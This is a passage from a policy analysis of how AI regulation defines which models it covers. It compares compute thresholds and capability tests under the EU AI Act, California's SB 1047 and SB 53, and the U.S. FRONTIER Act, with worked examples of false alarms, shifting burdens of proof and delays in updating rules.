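| Either signal | Nearly 20 | 260 | 802 |

Compared with screening by compute, testing every model catches 1.8 additional dangerous ones on average. It also takes 802 more tests and causes 80 more false alarms, or about 44 for each additional dangerous model caught. Preventing a catastrophe is well worth the false alarms if each one only requires a developer to write another report, but the choice is much harder if each one leads the government to ban a harmless product.

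Screening also misses two dangerous models, which never reach the later test. Even a perfect test would therefore raise the number caught only from about 16 to 18. A regulator who wants to catch more has to lower the compute threshold or find another way to bring in models below it.

### When the errors overlap

The errors might not be independent. At one extreme, the two dangerous models the test misses are also the two below the compute threshold, and all 98 harmless models the test wrongly flags are above it.

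| Rule | Result | Independent errors | Completely overlapping errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute, then a test | Dangerous models caught | About 16 | 18 |
| Compute, then a test | False alarms | 18 | 98 |
| Either signal | Dangerous models caught | Nearly 20 | 18 |
| Either signal | False alarms | 260 | 180 |

Overlapping errors remove most of the benefit of having two triggers. The either-signal rule no longer catches more of the dangerous models than compute alone, and the test after screening removes far fewer false alarms. Screening catches slightly more of the dangerous models than before, because both stages miss the same two models instead of different ones.

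The triggers' errors are likely to overlap somewhat. Models trained with more compute tend to know more biology, so a written biology quiz, like a compute threshold, may flag many harmless large models. Both a compute threshold and a test designed for chatbots could miss a narrow biological model. Dishonesty would also make the errors overlap, since a developer that understates its compute may also test its model badly.

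The two triggers can also err on different models. A small model that learned from a larger one's answers may use little compute but do well on the test. If each trigger catches every dangerous model the other misses, the either-signal rule catches all 20 dangerous models and screening catches 16.

A drafter should choose triggers that fail for different reasons, and have different people measure them. A cloud company's billing records and a government laboratory's test results are less likely to share an error than two figures from the same developer.

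### The EU's presumption

Under *Article 51* of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if suitable tests and benchmarks show that it has "high impact capabilities". The act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, but the developer can challenge that presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

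*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that these rules make the compute threshold sufficient but not necessary. The interim definition in President Biden's 2023 order made its threshold both sufficient and necessary. Under that definition, developers had no duty to report a general-purpose model trained with slightly fewer than 10^26 operations, whatever the model could do.

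A developer whose model is above the EU's threshold can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) says the argument must rest on the model's capabilities. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the same guidelines, the developer bears the burden of proof, and the Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model counts as posing systemic risk from the moment it first met the conditions. For example, a developer that crossed the threshold in March, ignored its duties and lost the argument in September would have been breaking the law for six months.

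The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it often is with capability tests. If the Commission had to prove that each model was dangerous, the rules would not cover models whose danger was uncertain. If models are presumed dangerous until the developer shows otherwise, those models stay covered, and developers have a reason to pay for better tests. But the developer chooses which evidence to present, so the Commission has to be able to run its own tests.

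California considered a version that placed more trust in developers. Under the June 2024 text of SB 1047, a developer could exempt its own model before training began by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that the model would be no more capable than one that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities or one that was already exempt. If the developer made an honest mistake, it could avoid blame by reporting the error within 30 days of finishing training and shutting the model down until it complied. By then the model would have existed for up to a month without the security that the bill required for other covered models. The Assembly committee removed the exemption later in June.

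The European Commission can also designate models, which lets it cover dangerous ones below the compute threshold. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It has said that for the models behind AI agents, the degree of autonomy or the use of tools can be decisive. But somebody has to notice the model first, and this system is still new. The panel held only its second regular meeting on November 23, 2026, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

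The threshold seems not to have changed by late 2026, despite pressure to raise it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to spare local companies. The following April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act to simplify the rules, but the Act's threshold was still 10^25 in September.

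Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since August 2 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, so a dispute about whether a model belongs in the category now involves a lot of money.

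### Using the harm to reset the proxy

Officials can use a definition of harm to decide whether a compute threshold is still in the right place, even though companies can't use it to determine in advance whether a law covers their models. Under SB 1047, which the California Legislature passed in August 2024, a state agency would have updated the compute thresholds each year from 2027 so that they applied to models with a "significant risk of causing or materially enabling critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. A nine-member board, including experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, would have had to approve the changes.

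Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations and a year of testing finds four models that could help cause mass casualties, trained with 4 × 10^25, 7 × 10^25, 1.5 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 operations. The threshold misses the first two. The agency might lower it to 2 × 10^25, half the compute of the smallest dangerous model, to leave a margin for better methods. If the smallest dangerous model had instead used 8 × 10^26, the agency could raise the threshold to 4 × 10^26 and exempt many harmless models from the law.

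The procedure had a weakness. The agency was to consider how much compute had gone into *covered* models identified as dangerous, which by definition were already above the threshold. If it looked only at those models, it could find reasons to raise the threshold but would never learn that the threshold was too high.

The agency could test some models below the threshold, but a random sample wouldn't help much. In the hypothetical with 1,000 models, 802 are below the threshold and two of those are dangerous. A random sample of 50 has only about a 12% chance of including at least one of the two. The agency would do better to test models with surprisingly good benchmark scores for their size. Employees could also report dangerous models. The bill protected workers at covered developers and their contractors who did so, even if the model was too small for the bill to cover.

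The EU instead requires the Commission to adjust the thresholds when necessary for them to "reflect the state of the art", which can advance beyond the level at which models become dangerous. Suppose a model needs 5 × 10^25 training operations to be able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, and officials keep the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run. If the largest run grows fivefold a year from 10^26, it reaches 2.5 × 10^27 after two years. The threshold rises from 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^26, so the law no longer covers the model, even though it is just as dangerous. The American limits on supercomputer exports followed the market in much the same way.

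### A threshold that officials can only raise

The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, has the better standard for setting a compute threshold, but it only lets officials raise the threshold. An Under Secretary of Commerce must set it where it best covers the models that "present catastrophic risk" and leaves out the ones that don't. The Under Secretary must consider factors including improvements in algorithms and hardware, and review the threshold at least every two years.

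Better algorithms are mostly a reason to lower a compute threshold. If testing found the four dangerous models described above, the Under Secretary would know that the bill missed two of them but could do nothing about it. When a threshold can only be raised, the Under Secretary can use it to exclude models that were wrongly covered, but models that were wrongly left out stay out unless Congress acts.

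The restriction has a reasonable purpose. Lowering a threshold, unlike raising it, imposes duties on companies that Congress left out, and legislators may want to make that decision themselves. A startup can also plan around a threshold that it knows won't fall. As a compromise, Congress could let the Under Secretary lower the threshold as far as a minimum written into the law, such as 10^25 operations. Congress would then have decided in advance which companies might be affected.

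The EU and the final version of SB 1047 let officials move the compute threshold either way. SB 53 lets officials only recommend changes.

### Matching the duty to the evidence

A crude trigger can justify a cheap duty but not an expensive one. In the hypothetical, 18 of the 198 models above the compute threshold are dangerous, or about 9%. Among models that also fail the test, the share is about 47% (16.2 out of 34.2). A duty is worth imposing if

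cost per covered model < share that are dangerous × harm prevented per dangerous model

Suppose a duty prevents an average of $100 million in harm when the model is dangerous. If a model has triggered only the compute threshold, the duty is worth spending up to about $9 million on per model. If the model has also triggered the test, that limit rises to about $47 million. A report that costs $500,000 is easily justified at the first stage, while a restriction on sales that costs $40 million is justified only at the second.

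Developers can't wait for test results before securing a data center, though. If security prevents an average of $1 billion in harm from each dangerous model, it is worth spending up to $91 million per model on it even at the first stage. Heim and Koessler's advice to attach light duties to compute is therefore sound for most duties, but the harm that security could prevent can be large enough to justify a heavier duty despite weak evidence.

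The FRONTIER Act arranges its duties in steps:

| Trigger | What follows |
| --- | --- |
| More than 10^26 operations | The developer publishes a report on each new model and reports critical safety incidents |
| Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | The developer registers, publishes and follows a safety framework, and pays for a yearly audit |
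| Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | A licensed evaluator assesses the developer at least every six months |
| A significant change in risk at one of these largest developers, for instance after an incident | Commerce can order an extra assessment |
| A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce can suspend or restrict the model |

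The duties in the first three rows increase with a company's revenue and spending, not with the danger its models pose. A company must meet both thresholds to move up a step. The startup that has spent billions on a frontier model but sold nothing would stay on the lowest step, as it would under SB 53. But if it started earning $2 billion a year, its revenue would pass $50 million in about nine days. Under the bill, a company's step depends on its figures on the first of each month, so the startup would move up within weeks instead of the following year. It would then normally have 90 days to publish its framework.

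At the largest developers, the evaluator provides evidence about danger itself. If new information or a newly discovered ability invalidates an earlier favorable assessment, the evaluator must report this to Commerce within seven days. A capability test can therefore lead to action between regular assessments, but only at companies rich enough to be required to have an evaluator.

The bill's emergency power also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations were about to help someone release a pathogen, the Secretary would have no power under the bill to suspend it, even with excellent evidence. A compute threshold helps officials choose which models to examine, but they no longer need it once they have strong evidence about a particular model. The bill could keep the threshold for routine duties and remove it from the emergency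 power.

### Complexity and delay

Every additional condition gives drafters another chance to make a mistake. The final SB 1047 also covered modified copies of covered models, which it called derivatives. Its provision on fine-tuned copies included only those whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this left out a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 to remove its safeguards, unless another part of the definition covered it, such as the one on combining a model with other software. Legislators probably didn't intend this gap, since cheap fine-tuning is the most likely way to make a copy dangerous. The same $10 million figure made more sense where the bill used it to decide when fine-tuning created a new covered model.

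Joint conditions also give companies more ways to avoid a law, since they need to stay below only one threshold. SB 1047 let developers reasonably assess their own training costs, so one whose estimate came to $103 million might have found an equally defensible estimate of $98 million, below the bill's $100 million threshold. With alternative conditions, a company can be sure it is outside the law only after checking every one, and some, such as expected performance, cannot be clearly determined.

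Updating the thresholds also takes time. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* reports that an American agency needs several months to several years to propose a rule, take public comments and publish the final version. White House review of important rules typically adds several months. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new threshold can't take effect until 180 days after publication. If officials noticed a problem only at their next two-yearly review and then took a year to write the rule, the correction could take effect three and a half years after the problem arose. At fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs would by then be about 280 times as big (5^3.5 ≈ 280).

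Lawsuits could delay a rule further. In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that a "small electric motor" could have up to three horsepower, and manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above one horsepower wasn't small. The department won because courts then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024. If Congress passed a definition like SB 1047's May text without clearly authorizing an agency to turn it into a yearly compute figure, developers could challenge each new figure in court.

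Congress can avoid much of this by specifying which thresholds an agency may change, setting a deadline and shortening the comment period. Agencies can also skip some steps in an emergency. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on exports of AI chips to China.

Delay in testing a single model is easier to handle. A law can require precautions as soon as a model crosses the compute threshold and lift them if the tests are reassuring. The developer then has a reason to finish the tests quickly, because the precautions burden it until then. If the precautions begin only after a bad result, the public bears the risk during testing, and the developer gains from slow tests.
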